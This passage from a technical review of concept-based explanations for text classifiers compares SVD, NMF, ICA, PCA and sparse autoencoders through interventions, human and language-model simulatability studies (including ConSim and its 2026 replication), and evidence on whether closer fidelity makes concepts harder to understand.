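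Ignoring the outputs is also risky, because the concepts may describe patterns that the network hardly uses. Braun and colleagues ran the experiment for this reason. Using both criteria seems better than relying on either alone, provided that someone checks whether the concepts recur with different seeds.

### What interventions add

Showing that a model uses a concept requires changing something and observing the result. The simplest intervention is to remove the concept from the rebuilt activation, but with a linear head this adds little, because it only reproduces the concept's contribution. Removing any direction that isn't at right angles to the head's weights has some effect, even if the direction is random or mixes two themes. TaCo also removes concepts, but it trains new classifiers afterwards, so its results don't show whether the original model used those concepts.

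Editing the text is more informative because the change passes through the whole classifier, and every activation is one that the encoder really produces. Yeh and colleagues did this with their IMDB model by adding five typical passages for one concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction was 0.516 at first, where 1 is fully positive. It changed as follows:

| Typical words in the concept's passages | Average prediction after adding them |
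|---|---|
| "worst", "awful" | 0.103 |
| "not", "too" | 0.364 |
| "movies", "like" | 0.594 |
| "excellent", "wonderful" | 0.678 |

The directions of these effects fit the concepts, and the differences in size are large. However, any classifier of film reviews should respond to passages such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". The experiment doesn't compare these passages with equally negative ones that score low on the concept, so it can't separate the effect of the concept from that of negative language in general.

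A stricter test would use the explanation to predict how editing a text changes the label score. Suppose the explanation includes a concept named "praise for the acting", and each unit of it adds 2 to the label score. An analyst could replace sentences like "the two leads are superb" with neutral ones in many reviews and measure how far the concept score falls. If it falls by 0.4 on average and the explanation is right, the label score should fall by 0.8 through this concept and change little through the others. The analyst would also replace sentences that praise the music. If the "acting" score falls just as much, the concept is about praise in general, even if it preserves the outputs well.

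## Whether explanations help someone predict the model

If an explanation describes a classifier correctly, someone who has studied the explanation should be able to predict how the classifier will label new texts. Simulatability measures how well a person or language model, called the simulator, makes these predictions. The score is normally the share of texts for which the simulator's answer matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

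This tests the explanation as a whole. Good directions with misleading names should get a low score, and so should clear names for concepts that barely affect the label. However, a low score doesn't show which part caused it.

### Studying the explanations, then predicting without them

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues divide a simulatability test into three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator learns what the task is and may see a global explanation, which lists the most important concepts for each class.
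2. In the learning phase, the simulator sees some texts with the classifier's predictions, and perhaps a local explanation of each prediction.
3. In the evaluation phase, the simulator predicts the classifier's labels for new texts, without seeing any explanations of them.

Showing explanations in the last phase would give away the answers. If a test review came with the note "complaints about the plot: strongly supports negative", the simulator could answer "negative" without understanding anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal (2020) make this point in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, where one of the explanations they study even includes the predicted probability.

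*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) doesn't follow this rule. It uses a trained model as the simulator and gives it explanations for the test texts too, on the grounds that explanations only point to parts of the input and add no information. But the choice of parts can add information. If an explanation picks out only "superb" from a mixed review, the simulator can guess that the label was "positive".

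The test also needs texts that the classifier got wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly. A simulator who ignores the explanations and judges whether each review is positive will score about 90%. If the test reviews are chosen so that the classifier got half of them wrong, the same strategy scores only 50%. To do better, the simulator has to know something about the classifier's mistakes. For example, COCKATIEL's concept "middling movie" might lead the simulator to predict "negative" for a lukewarm review whose writer liked the film.

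Finally, the test needs a baseline without explanations. A simulator can learn something about the classifier from examples of its predictions alone, so the effect of the explanations is the difference between the simulator's scores with and without them.

### What people learned from explanations of text

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates with these precautions. In the text experiments, the students predicted how a neural network labelled short excerpts from film reviews. They first studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and guessed its labels for a set of test texts. They then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again on the same test texts. In a second type of test, counterfactual simulation, the students saw a review and its label and guessed what the network would predict after some of the words changed.

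The study covered five kinds of explanation, none based on matrix decomposition:

- LIME estimates a weight for each of a few important words.
- Anchor finds words whose presence almost guarantees the prediction.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the label.
- The prototype method shows a similar training example.
- The composite method combines the other four.

Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the labels on text. The explanations changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, depending on the method, and none of the changes was statistically significant. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a similar result for a model that answers questions about pictures, where highlighting parts of the picture did not help people predict its answers.

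The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each combination of method and data type had only about four completed tests. For the composite method, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. The students also couldn't look back at the examples while guessing, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

Explanations sometimes seem to help with individual texts. The network labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The students had to predict its label for a version with "bothers" instead of "sucks" and some other small changes. LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" outweighed "sucks", which suggested that the label would stay the same, and it did. Among the students with LIME or prototype explanations, three out of six answered correctly before seeing the explanations and five out of six did afterwards.

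Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating on text, 4.8, but raised the students' accuracy by only one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that better-rated explanations led to more correct answers, which is a reason not to rely on user ratings when choosing between concept methods.

### Human tests of text concepts since 2025

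The closest thing to a human simulation study of a matrix decomposition on text is by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They introduce ECO-Concept, a classifier with built-in concepts that uses feedback from a language model to make those concepts easier to understand. They compare it with COCKATIEL, which uses NMF, and with two other methods. Participants saw explanations and guessed the models' labels for beer reviews and news articles:

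| Explanation | Beer: correct guesses | Beer: confidence | News: correct guesses | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

COCKATIEL's gains of 16 and 12.5 points are much larger than anything Hase and Bansal found on text. But participants saw explanations of the same predictions they had to guess, so the explanations could reveal the answers. The models also labelled most of the sample texts correctly, so careful readers could do well without knowing anything about the models. The results show that people can infer a label from COCKATIEL's explanation of a prediction, which is a much weaker finding than that they can predict the classifier's behaviour on new texts.

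Sun and colleagues also report that people were generally less confident with the competing methods' explanations than with no explanations, and conclude that confusing explanations reduce trust. COCKATIEL's explanations lowered confidence on beer reviews but slightly raised it on news.

In a separate test, participants had to find the odd one out among four examples, three of which belonged to the same concept. They succeeded 63% to 85% of the time with COCKATIEL's concepts, depending on the dataset, and 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept's, compared with 25% for guessing. People can therefore usually see what the examples of an NMF concept have in common, although this test doesn't involve the classifier's predictions.

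*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more open-ended study, in which five doctoral students each spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier with the SAEfarer tool and then gave feedback in interviews. They did not have to predict the classifier's labels. They generally liked the tool, but some found concepts whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own texts, partly because words outside the short snippet on the screen can affect a concept's score.

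There still seems to be no published study in which people learn from SVD or NMF concepts and then predict a text classifier's labels for new, unexplained texts. One obstacle is cost, since comparing many methods requires many participants. Another is that some researchers distrust the results. Le Bail and colleagues call human evaluation impossible to reproduce and prefer automatic measures of how similar a concept's texts are.

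### ConSim: language models in place of people

*ConSim* replaces the human participants with language models. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, for about $7. To justify using language models, they cite earlier work in which models and people led to similar conclusions about explanations, but they acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order.

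The experiment used four datasets: film reviews from IMDB and from Rotten Tomatoes, biographies of people in the ten most common occupations in the BIOS dataset, and tweets that each express one of four emotions. The classifiers were Llama-3-8B and two versions each of DistilBERT and T5, one with the added ReLU that NMF needs and one without it.

Each test used 40 texts, 20 for learning and 20 for evaluation, and the classifier had mislabelled half of the 40. The learning texts therefore include some strange predictions, such as "professor" for a garage mechanic who bought cheap cars in high school.

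The global explanation describes each important concept, usually by its top words, and lists the classes that the concept affects. Because language models are poor at comparing numbers, Poché and colleagues replace each importance score with one of four symbols, from two minus signs to two plus signs.

The prompts also vary in how much information they give the simulator. Some contain only the task description and the global explanation, others add the learning texts, and the fullest also include a local explanation for each learning text. Each type of prompt has a matching baseline without explanations.

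Half of the prompt types hide the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". Otherwise, a language model might classify the biographies itself, which it can do well without help, instead of predicting the classifier's output. With the names hidden, it has to work out what "Class_0" means from the examples and explanations.

### Ranking by pairwise wins

Scores from different settings are hard to compare, because predicting one of ten occupations is harder than predicting one of two sentiments. Poché and colleagues therefore use Copeland's method, a voting rule that treats each setting as a ballot. For every pair of methods, they count how often each has the higher score across settings that differ only in the method, with ties counting as half a win. They then rank each method by how many others it beats or equals in at least half of these comparisons.

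NMF came first, SAEs and ICA shared second place, and single neurons came fourth. PCA and SVD came sixth and seventh, behind the baseline with no explanation at all. These are NMF's results against each alternative:

| Alternative | NMF's win rate | NMF's average lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 53% | 1.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 58% | 2.6 |
| ICA | 60% | 4.2 |
| No explanation | 65% | 7.6 |
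| PCA | 66% | 8.8 |
| SVD | 68% | 9.9 |

Scores vary widely around these averages. The standard deviations range from 8 to 16 points, partly because each score comes from only 20 predictions, so a single answer changes it by 5 points.

The small lead over single neurons weakens the argument that decomposition is necessary. On the version of DistilBERT with a ReLU, single neurons ranked first, ahead of NMF. The ReLU may make neurons easier to interpret because it prevents negative values. NMF's win rates come only from models with a ReLU, so they don't show whether NMF would also beat single neurons on an unmodified classifier.

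The ranking was fairly consistent. NMF came first on all four datasets and, in a smaller set of experiments, also with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as simulators. The finding that PCA does worse than no explanation is less consistent. The paper repeats it for the smaller set, but its table shows PCA ranked slightly above no explanation with all three simulators.

### The gains come from prompts with hidden names

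The overall ranking combines prompts with visible and hidden class names, and the two give very different results. This table shows how much the explanations from NMF, SAEs and ICA changed the average score, in percentage points:

| What the simulator sees | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanation, compared with the task description alone | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| Global explanation and examples, compared with examples alone | −0.3 | +5.8 |
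| Global and local explanations and examples, compared with examples alone | −0.5 | +4.4 |

When GPT-4o-mini could see the class names, the explanations made almost no difference. Poché and colleagues suspect that it classified the texts directly and ignored the concepts. Even when the names were hidden, local explanations didn't help if the simulator already had the global explanation.

The ranking depends mainly on the prompts with hidden names. Hiding the names lowered the score by 15.2 points when the simulator had only examples, and adding the global explanation recovered 5.8 of those points. The explanation may have helped by describing the classifier, or just by revealing which class was which.

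### Top words against other labels

*ConSim* also compares its two ways of describing concepts, top words and labels matched from a prepared list. The top words ranked first on all four datasets and with all three simulators. The matched labels usually came second, but on IMDB they ranked below giving no explanation. However, the matched labels came first on the version of T5 without a ReLU, and only about half of the differences with GPT-4o-mini were statistically significant.

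*ConSim* did not test labels written by a language model, leaving that for future work. Poché, Jourdan and new co-authors tested them in a follow-up study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The top words still did significantly better than these labels in five of the six prompt types with concepts, and there was no significant difference in the sixth.

This is surprising, given how popular such labels are. Short labels may leave out details that a list of words preserves. The result may also be specific to language models as simulators, since people might find "dental care" easier to use than five words, two of which are irrelevant.

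### The 2026 replication

The main purpose of the September 2026 follow-up study was to repeat *ConSim*. Poché and colleagues used ready-made classifiers, so they replaced NMF with semi-NMF. Qwen-3.5-9B was the main simulator, and some experiments also used Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The study kept IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and BIOS, replaced the tweets with another emotion dataset, and added news articles and GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 fine-grained labels. For BIOS and GoEmotions, each test covered only three classes that the classifier tends to confuse.

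They also made the scores more reliable by combining 100 predictions in each one instead of 20. A new prompt format placed each learning text next to its label and explanation, described importance in words, and asked for one prediction at a time. This raised the scores for eight of the ten prompt types and mostly preserved the differences between settings.

With the original prompt format, a plain SAE ranked first, followed by ICA and then semi-NMF, with PCA and SVD at the bottom. With the new format, the SAE was still first, but semi-NMF moved ahead of ICA.

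The differences between methods were small when the class names were visible. The SAE did better than each of the other methods in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but its average lead was only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The only other significant difference was that ICA did better than SVD.

The SAE's explanations also added little compared with no explanation. They generally raised the score by one to three points with Qwen, Gemma and Phi as simulators, but lowered it with Llama. Llama also agreed with the classifiers less often than the other simulators did, so it may have been too weak for the task. Other kinds of explanation did no better. LIME's word weights led to a significant gain only with Qwen, and written justifications of the predictions didn't reliably help any of the simulators.

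### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

Poché and colleagues propose that, when the class names are visible, the simulators mostly classify the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. If the classifier labels a dentist's biography "surgeon" and the text mentions a dental clinic, a simulator that has learned how the classifier behaves should answer "surgeon", but one that classifies the text itself answers "dentist", whatever the explanation contains.

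The paper's evidence includes scores from prompts that contain only the task description and the class names. Without examples, predictions or explanations, a simulator has no information about the particular classifier. Half of the classifier's labels are wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets with these prompts.

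A score of 0.7 means that the simulator also matched many of the classifier's mistakes. Matching every correct prediction gives only 0.5, so at least 0.2 must come from the misclassified half, which means the simulator matched at least 40% of the errors. This is probably because some texts mislead almost any reader. If a biography of a dentist describes only operations in a hospital, both the classifier and the simulator may answer "surgeon". Including misclassified texts therefore doesn't remove the shortcut completely, and a score of 0.7 means little without the baseline for the same texts.

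On IMDB, simulators that saw no examples matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. This is no better than chance, since there are two classes and half of the classifier's labels were wrong.

The simulators also gave mostly the same answers whatever the prompt contained. Any two prompt types led to the same answer for 77% to 90% of texts, even when one had only class names and the other included examples and explanations.

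The most striking comparison involves the occupations dentist, physician and surgeon. For "dentist", these were the first important concepts from two methods:

| Method | Highest-scoring words | Effect on "dentist" |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | Scholarship, scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty | Opposes |
| Sparse autoencoder | D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified, registry | Supports |

The SAE's concept looks much more useful, but the average score was 0.712 with both methods.

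This fits the shortcut hypothesis, but there is another possible reason. A concept about dentistry that supports the label "dentist" adds no information the simulator would need to predict that label, so the simulator could take the explanation into account and still give the same answers. Poché and colleagues accept that their results don't show the simulators ignore the explanations.

A surprising concept could be more informative, but the test might not show this. In *ConSim*, the concept with Indian names and places supported "dentist". Knowing this would help a simulator predict some mistakes, but only if the 20 evaluation texts included Indian people who weren't dentists. One evaluation text is about a Dr Shaileshwar Kumar, but he works at a dental clinic, so the answer is obvious without the concept.

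The explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where classes such as "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral" are easy to confuse. Without explanations, the simulators did worse there than on other datasets, which left more room for improvement.

Clearer instructions generally lowered the scores in the replication. The prompt in *ConSim* describes the simulator itself as a classifier and asks for the class of each text, without mentioning that it should imitate another model. One version of the prompt in the replication explicitly asked the simulator to reproduce a classifier's output, even when it disagreed with that output.

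### When the explanation reveals the hidden names

Hiding the class names stops a simulator from answering "dentist" directly, but the explanation can still reveal which class is which. To show this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class.

If the hidden classes are dentist, physician and surgeon, and the baseline's explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon", the simulator can answer "Class_0" whenever a biography seems to be about a surgeon. It can then solve the task itself, as it does when the class names are visible, even though the explanation doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons.

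When the names were hidden, this baseline scored highest, 2.2 points above the SAE on average and 13.8 points above no explanation. When the names were visible, its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.2 points, as one would expect from an explanation that contains only the names.

The SAE's explanations raised the score by about 11.6 points (13.8 minus 2.2) when names were hidden, but generally by only one to three points with the same simulator when names were visible. Most of the 11.6-point gain therefore probably comes from the explanations revealing the names.

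The example prompt in *ConSim* has the same problem. It explains a T5 classifier with NMF, and for nine of the ten occupations, the top words of an important concept include the occupation's name. The concept for "attorney" has "attorneys", "attorney" and "lawyer", and the one for "psychologist" has "psychotherapy" and "psychologist". The exception is "physician", whose concepts include "medicine" and "doctors". Even with the class names hidden, a simulator could match nearly every class to its occupation from these lists.

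Poché and colleagues point out that removing the class names from the explanations would not be enough, because synonyms and related words can reveal them too. "Scalpel" and "operation" suggest surgeons almost as clearly as "surgeon" does. A good explanation of a classifier that recognises surgeons will usually include such words, so the leak is hard to prevent without removing useful content.

### Making the test harder to cheat

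Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

- Include more texts that the classifier got wrong.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
- Use several simulators, report the results for each, and give preference to more capable ones.
- Repeat the test with enough random seeds, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
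- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The first recommendation works better with many classes than with two. If the classifier got 80% of the test texts wrong, a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 20%. But with two classes, a simulator that always gave the opposite label would score 80%, and it could pick up this rule from the learning texts. With two classes, both strategies score 50% only if the classifier gets exactly half of the test texts right.

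The leakage baseline is easy to run and seems the most useful addition. If a concept method does no better than a list of class names, there is no evidence that its concepts helped the simulator understand the classifier. If the simulator can already see the class names, the ordinary baseline without explanations serves the same purpose.

Researchers could also test classifiers with a known quirk. For example, they could train one on biographies in which most of the dentists have Indian names, then have simulators predict its output for people with Indian names and other occupations. Knowing what the classes mean wouldn't be enough to predict the classifier's mistakes, but a concept for Indian names would help a lot.

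The replication used only simulators with at most 15 billion parameters, none of which reasoned step by step before answering. They are far weaker than the best language models of late 2026. A stronger model might follow the explanations more carefully, or it might solve the classification task even better and rely on them less. The simulators had also probably seen each task in training or already knew enough to solve it.

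### How much of the original ranking survives

The low positions of PCA and SVD are the best-supported part of the ranking, since both also ranked low with different classifiers and a different simulator. However, this may be largely because the class names were hidden. SVD directions often mix themes, so their top words are a poor guide to which class is which. This is a disadvantage for a reader, but it doesn't mean the directions are less informative about the classifier. When the names were visible, SVD was significantly worse than only the SAE and ICA, and by a small margin.

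The replication also supports the finding that SAEs, ICA and factorizations with non-negative scores do better than no explanation across prompts with visible and hidden names combined. On the prompts with visible names alone, the benefit is small and disappears with the weakest simulator.

NMF's first place remains untested, since Semi-NMF's position behind the SAE doesn't show how ordinary NMF would have done. The SAEs in *ConSim* also lacked recent improvements, and Poché and colleagues warned that the SAEs' results were probably too low. A fair comparison would need classifiers with a ReLU, current SAEs and visible class names, and preferably some human simulators.

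## Whether a closer fit makes concepts harder to understand

For a given number of concepts, SVD rebuilds the activations at least as well as any other decomposition, but it ranked at or near the bottom in both simulatability studies. NMF, which fits slightly worse, ranked first in the original study. This looks like a trade-off in which a closer fit to the model makes concepts harder to understand. Researchers have written about such a trade-off since at least 2016, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

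### A trade-off between fit and length

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the word-weighting method LIME. They describe a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability, and look for the simple model s that minimises

L(f, s) + Ω(s)

L measures how badly s imitates the classifier f on copies of the text with some words removed, and copies close to the original count more. Ω measures the complexity of s. For text, it is zero if s uses at most K words and infinite otherwise.

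This definition almost guarantees a trade-off. Any s that uses five words can also be written with six, by giving the sixth a weight of zero, so the best possible fit never gets worse as K rises and usually improves. The same is true as the number of concepts in a decomposition rises. But Ω only counts words, and a short list can still be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability also depends on the audience. They justify limiting the number of words by pointing out that nobody can follow hundreds of weighted features.

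Zhang and colleagues claimed more broadly in their paper on ICE that raising fidelity can lower interpretability and vice versa. They tested PCA, NMF and k-means with human participants, using the same number of concepts for each method, so differences in explanation length can't account for their results.

### PCA, NMF and clustering with human participants

Zhang and colleagues measured the fidelity of ICE, which explains image classifiers, on two ResNet50 networks, one trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on 200 bird species. They decomposed the last feature map separately for each class, using between 5 and 50 concepts. They then passed the rebuilt activations through the classifier head and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same, along with the relative error in the true class's score.

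PCA did best on both measures, NMF came close and k-means was worst. All three improved with more concepts, though NMF fell further behind PCA. Unlike NMF, PCA has the advantage of also storing the mean activation.

The human experiment had 157 participants, recruited online and divided into nine groups. Each group saw the concepts from one method for one classifier. Participants looked at a picture with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region matched, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right. Five example pictures represented each concept.

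| Classifier | Method | Correct matches | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 77.7% |
| | k-means | 66.3% | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 69.3% |
| | k-means | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | NMF | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| | k-means | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| | PCA | 57.0% | 61.1% |

NMF beat PCA by a wide margin in all three settings (p < 0.001 each time). Its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues also write that k-means concepts are more interpretable than PCA's, but the difference was not significant for Inception-V3 (p = 0.25).

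The true gap between NMF and PCA may be even larger. The analysis left out participants who scored below 20%. If this rule applied to the 15 test pictures, it would remove about 40% of people who guess at random, and the remaining guessers would average about 27%. The average scores of groups that often had to guess are therefore probably too high.

On ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were about as confident as the others, even though they got most of their answers wrong. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy only on birds. A developer who asks colleagues whether PCA concepts seem clear could easily get a misleading answer.

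These results don't show a general trade-off between close fit and ease of understanding. PCA fits better than NMF and is harder to understand, as a trade-off would imply. But NMF fits better than k-means, and people understood it at least as well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fidelity and interpretability measure different aspects of performance.

PCA's result may be partly due to the study's choice of example pictures. Participants saw only the highest-scoring pictures for each concept, so they saw only one end of each PCA contrast. The task also tests whether people can recognise a concept, not whether they can predict the classifier's output. The percentages may not carry over to text, because a dog's ear is much easier to highlight than a complaint about a plot.

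### An older result from topic models

An earlier study with human participants also used text, though without a classifier. It examined topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. None of these numbers can be negative, so a topic model resembles NMF applied to word counts. The study, *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. It measured fit by how well each model predicted the words in documents it had not seen.

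They then gave people two tasks. In word intrusion, participants saw a topic's five most probable words plus one from outside the topic, and had to find the intruder. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis", although the model had put it in the topic. In topic intrusion, participants read the beginning of a document and had to pick which of four topics didn't belong to it.

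The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best but did worst in tests with people. The improvement in fit was small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each unseen word about 4% more probability on average than LDA, the most common topic model. It had the highest likelihood in only three of the six comparisons, but on a second measure of prediction it did best in five.

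Chang and colleagues suggest that the word test may be unfair to this model. Because its topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being shown, which makes it harder to spot even if the displayed topic is coherent.

More topics also tended to improve the fit and make the intruding words harder to find. The researchers suggest that very fine-grained topics are less useful to people. But in the topic test, the number of topics made almost no difference for two of the three models.

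In this study, fit means fit to the texts, so it is closer to reconstruction error than to fidelity. The experiment shows that a better fit can't replace a test with people, and it somewhat supports the idea that finer concepts are harder to use. It doesn't show that an accurate description has to be hard to understand.

### The same fit from different directions

The mathematics of decomposition gives a stronger reason to doubt a general trade-off. Since an invertible matrix can swap one set of directions for another without changing any rebuilt activation, the same fit can come with very different concepts. In the three-review example, such a change of basis turns SVD's concepts into NMF's. Ignoring their lengths, the SVD directions are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Adding them gives praise, and subtracting them gives complaint:

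(1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0)

(1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, −1) = (0, 1, 2)

The scores change to match:

praise = 0.29 · (first SVD score) + 0.35 · (second SVD score)

complaint = 0.29 · (first SVD score) − 0.35 · (second SVD score)

For the praise-only review, the SVD scores of 1.73 and 1.41 become 1 and 0.

In this example, SVD and NMF rebuild identical activations, so they have the same reconstruction error, label agreement and KL divergence. This is true for any classifier head, including one with hidden layers. But only NMF's two concepts are easy to name. SVD's close fit therefore doesn't explain why its concepts are hard to understand, since NMF fits equally well.

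Researchers run into the same issue when they look for known variables inside a network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which a search among individual neurons finds no match because of an arbitrary choice of basis. After a change of basis, the first two hidden dimensions equal the network's first two inputs.

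*ConSim* comes close to testing this, because ICA differs from PCA only in its basis. ICA's explanations beat PCA's in 61% of comparisons, with an average lead of 5.2 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because Poché and colleagues chose the number of concepts separately for each method and used language models instead of people as simulators. A cleaner experiment would fix one set of rebuilt activations, express it in several bases and show each version to people.

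### Constraints, long lists and short descriptions

The change-of-basis argument doesn't mean that clarity is always free. An analyst may have to give up some fit at three points.

Constraints can make a decomposition fit the data less closely. NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, which makes no difference to its fit for the three-review matrix but can worsen its fit to other data. In Fel and colleagues' tests on ResNet50, NMF fitted almost as well as PCA, while k-means, which has a much stricter constraint, fitted less well.

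The number of concepts shown can matter more. Suppose 30 concepts each add 0.1 to a label score of 3. Even if the decomposition is perfect, a list of the top five concepts accounts for only 0.5 of the score. Under the 5% threshold for showing a concept in *ConSim*, the explanation for this class could be empty. At most 19 concepts per class can pass that threshold. A fidelity score for a decomposition with 500 concepts is therefore a poor measure of the fidelity of the explanation that someone reads.

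*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* measured the benefit of using more concepts to explain an image classifier. Going from 10 to 100 concepts per class raised the insertion score from 0.941 to 0.992 and the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956 (higher is better for both). Almost all of the improvement in deletion had occurred by 50 concepts. The researchers kept 25, partly because longer explanations are harder to interpret, but they did not measure how much harder.

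The remaining difficulty comes from describing a direction in a few words. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied this with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same vector space. They applied SVD to the weights of CLIP's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of an image, so they needed no activations. They described each singular vector with 5 to 50 terms from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.

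They compared three ways to choose the terms:

- Taking the terms most similar to the vector gave coherent lists, but adding up the terms' vectors rebuilt the original poorly. Longer lists barely helped, because they covered the same part of its meaning.
- A standard method called matching pursuit picks whichever term best fits the part not yet explained. It rebuilt the vectors well, but the lists were disjointed even with five terms.
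- Their own method, COMP, adds a bonus for similarity to the terms already chosen. Its results fell between the other two on both counts, and a larger bonus favours coherence.

This trade-off comes only from the choice of words, since the vector and the number of terms stay the same. For one vector, COMP returned terms including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another, it returned "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests a concept of things in pairs.

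A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Repetitive descriptions get higher ratings, so five near-synonyms for red would score well even if the vector also represented something else. COMP's coefficients are all positive, so its descriptions cover only one end of each singular vector.

Even 50 terms did not rebuild every vector perfectly. But when Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors in the last layer with their rebuilt versions, CLIP's classification accuracy barely changed on several datasets, so some of what the descriptions leave out apparently has little effect on the output.

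### Which measures go with simulatability

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues also compared their ranking of decompositions with the rankings from eleven simpler measures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite:

| Measure | Correlation with simulatability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the outputs | 0.459 |
| Output error | 0.420 |
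| Reconstruction error | 0.394 |
| Completeness | 0.281 |
| Covariance between concepts | 0.215 |
| Number of concepts shown | 0.204 |
| Share of concepts shown | 0.106 |
| Similarity between concept directions | 0.073 |
| Total number of concepts | −0.077 |
| Number of concepts active in a text | −0.382 |
| Share of concepts active in a text | −0.620 |

For the divergence and the two errors, a positive correlation means a smaller value went with higher simulatability. A closer fit therefore went with more useful explanations, the opposite of a trade-off. The relationship is moderate, since a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

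Poché and colleagues write that simulatability falls as complexity rises, and suggest that simulatability measures a compromise between complexity and faithfulness. But only three of the seven complexity measures correlate negatively with simulatability, and one of those correlations is close to zero. Explanations that showed more concepts did slightly better, perhaps because the filter had already removed the unimportant ones.

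The strongest correlation is for the share of active concepts. NMF and sparse autoencoders give many zero scores, while PCA, SVD and ICA give almost none. But the two groups also differ in whether scores can be negative, so the correlation can't show which property helps. Sparsity isn't essential, because ICA tied for second place even though almost none of its scores are zero.

The positive correlations between fit and usefulness seem to conflict with SVD's low rank. If SVD had the best fit of five methods and was the least useful, the correlation could be no higher than 0, even if the other four methods ranked in the same order on both measures. So SVD can't consistently have had both the best fit and the worst result.

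The likely reason is that the methods used different numbers of concepts. SVD is guaranteed to fit best only when the methods use the same number, so an SVD with 20 concepts can fit worse than an NMF with 150. Fit may also matter mainly up to a point. A decomposition that loses information the classifier head uses can't explain the predictions, but once it keeps enough of that information, the choice of directions matters more than a closer fit.

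Poché and colleagues offer a similar explanation for SVD. SVD packs the information from all texts into as few dimensions as possible, whereas useful concepts seem to spread it over many dimensions, with only a few active in each text. For example, SVD's first direction is active in all three reviews, while each NMF concept is absent from one.

All these correlations were measured with language models as simulators, and the 2026 replication by Poché and colleagues suggests that explanations helped mainly by revealing hidden class names. A concept that is active in few texts is more likely to belong to a single class, so its words are more likely to reveal that class. The correlation of −0.62 may therefore partly reflect how well a method reveals class names. The positive correlations for fit could have a similar cause, if decompositions that preserve the outputs also separate the classes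 better. The figures are weak evidence about human understanding, but they don't support the idea that a closer fit makes concepts harder to understand.

### Training a classifier to have clearer concepts

Some researchers have tried to get both accuracy and clarity by training for both. ECO-Concept, from Sun and colleagues, does this for text classifiers. The classifier computes how strongly each word belongs to each of 20 concepts, adds up each concept's strengths over the text, and predicts the label from the totals with a linear layer.

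After an initial round of training, GPT-4o summarises each concept from its ten strongest examples. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the summary and marks the matching words in other texts. Training penalises the squared difference between these marks and the classifier's word strengths, with a higher penalty for more important concepts. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, the target strengths are zero, so training pushes the concept towards disappearing.

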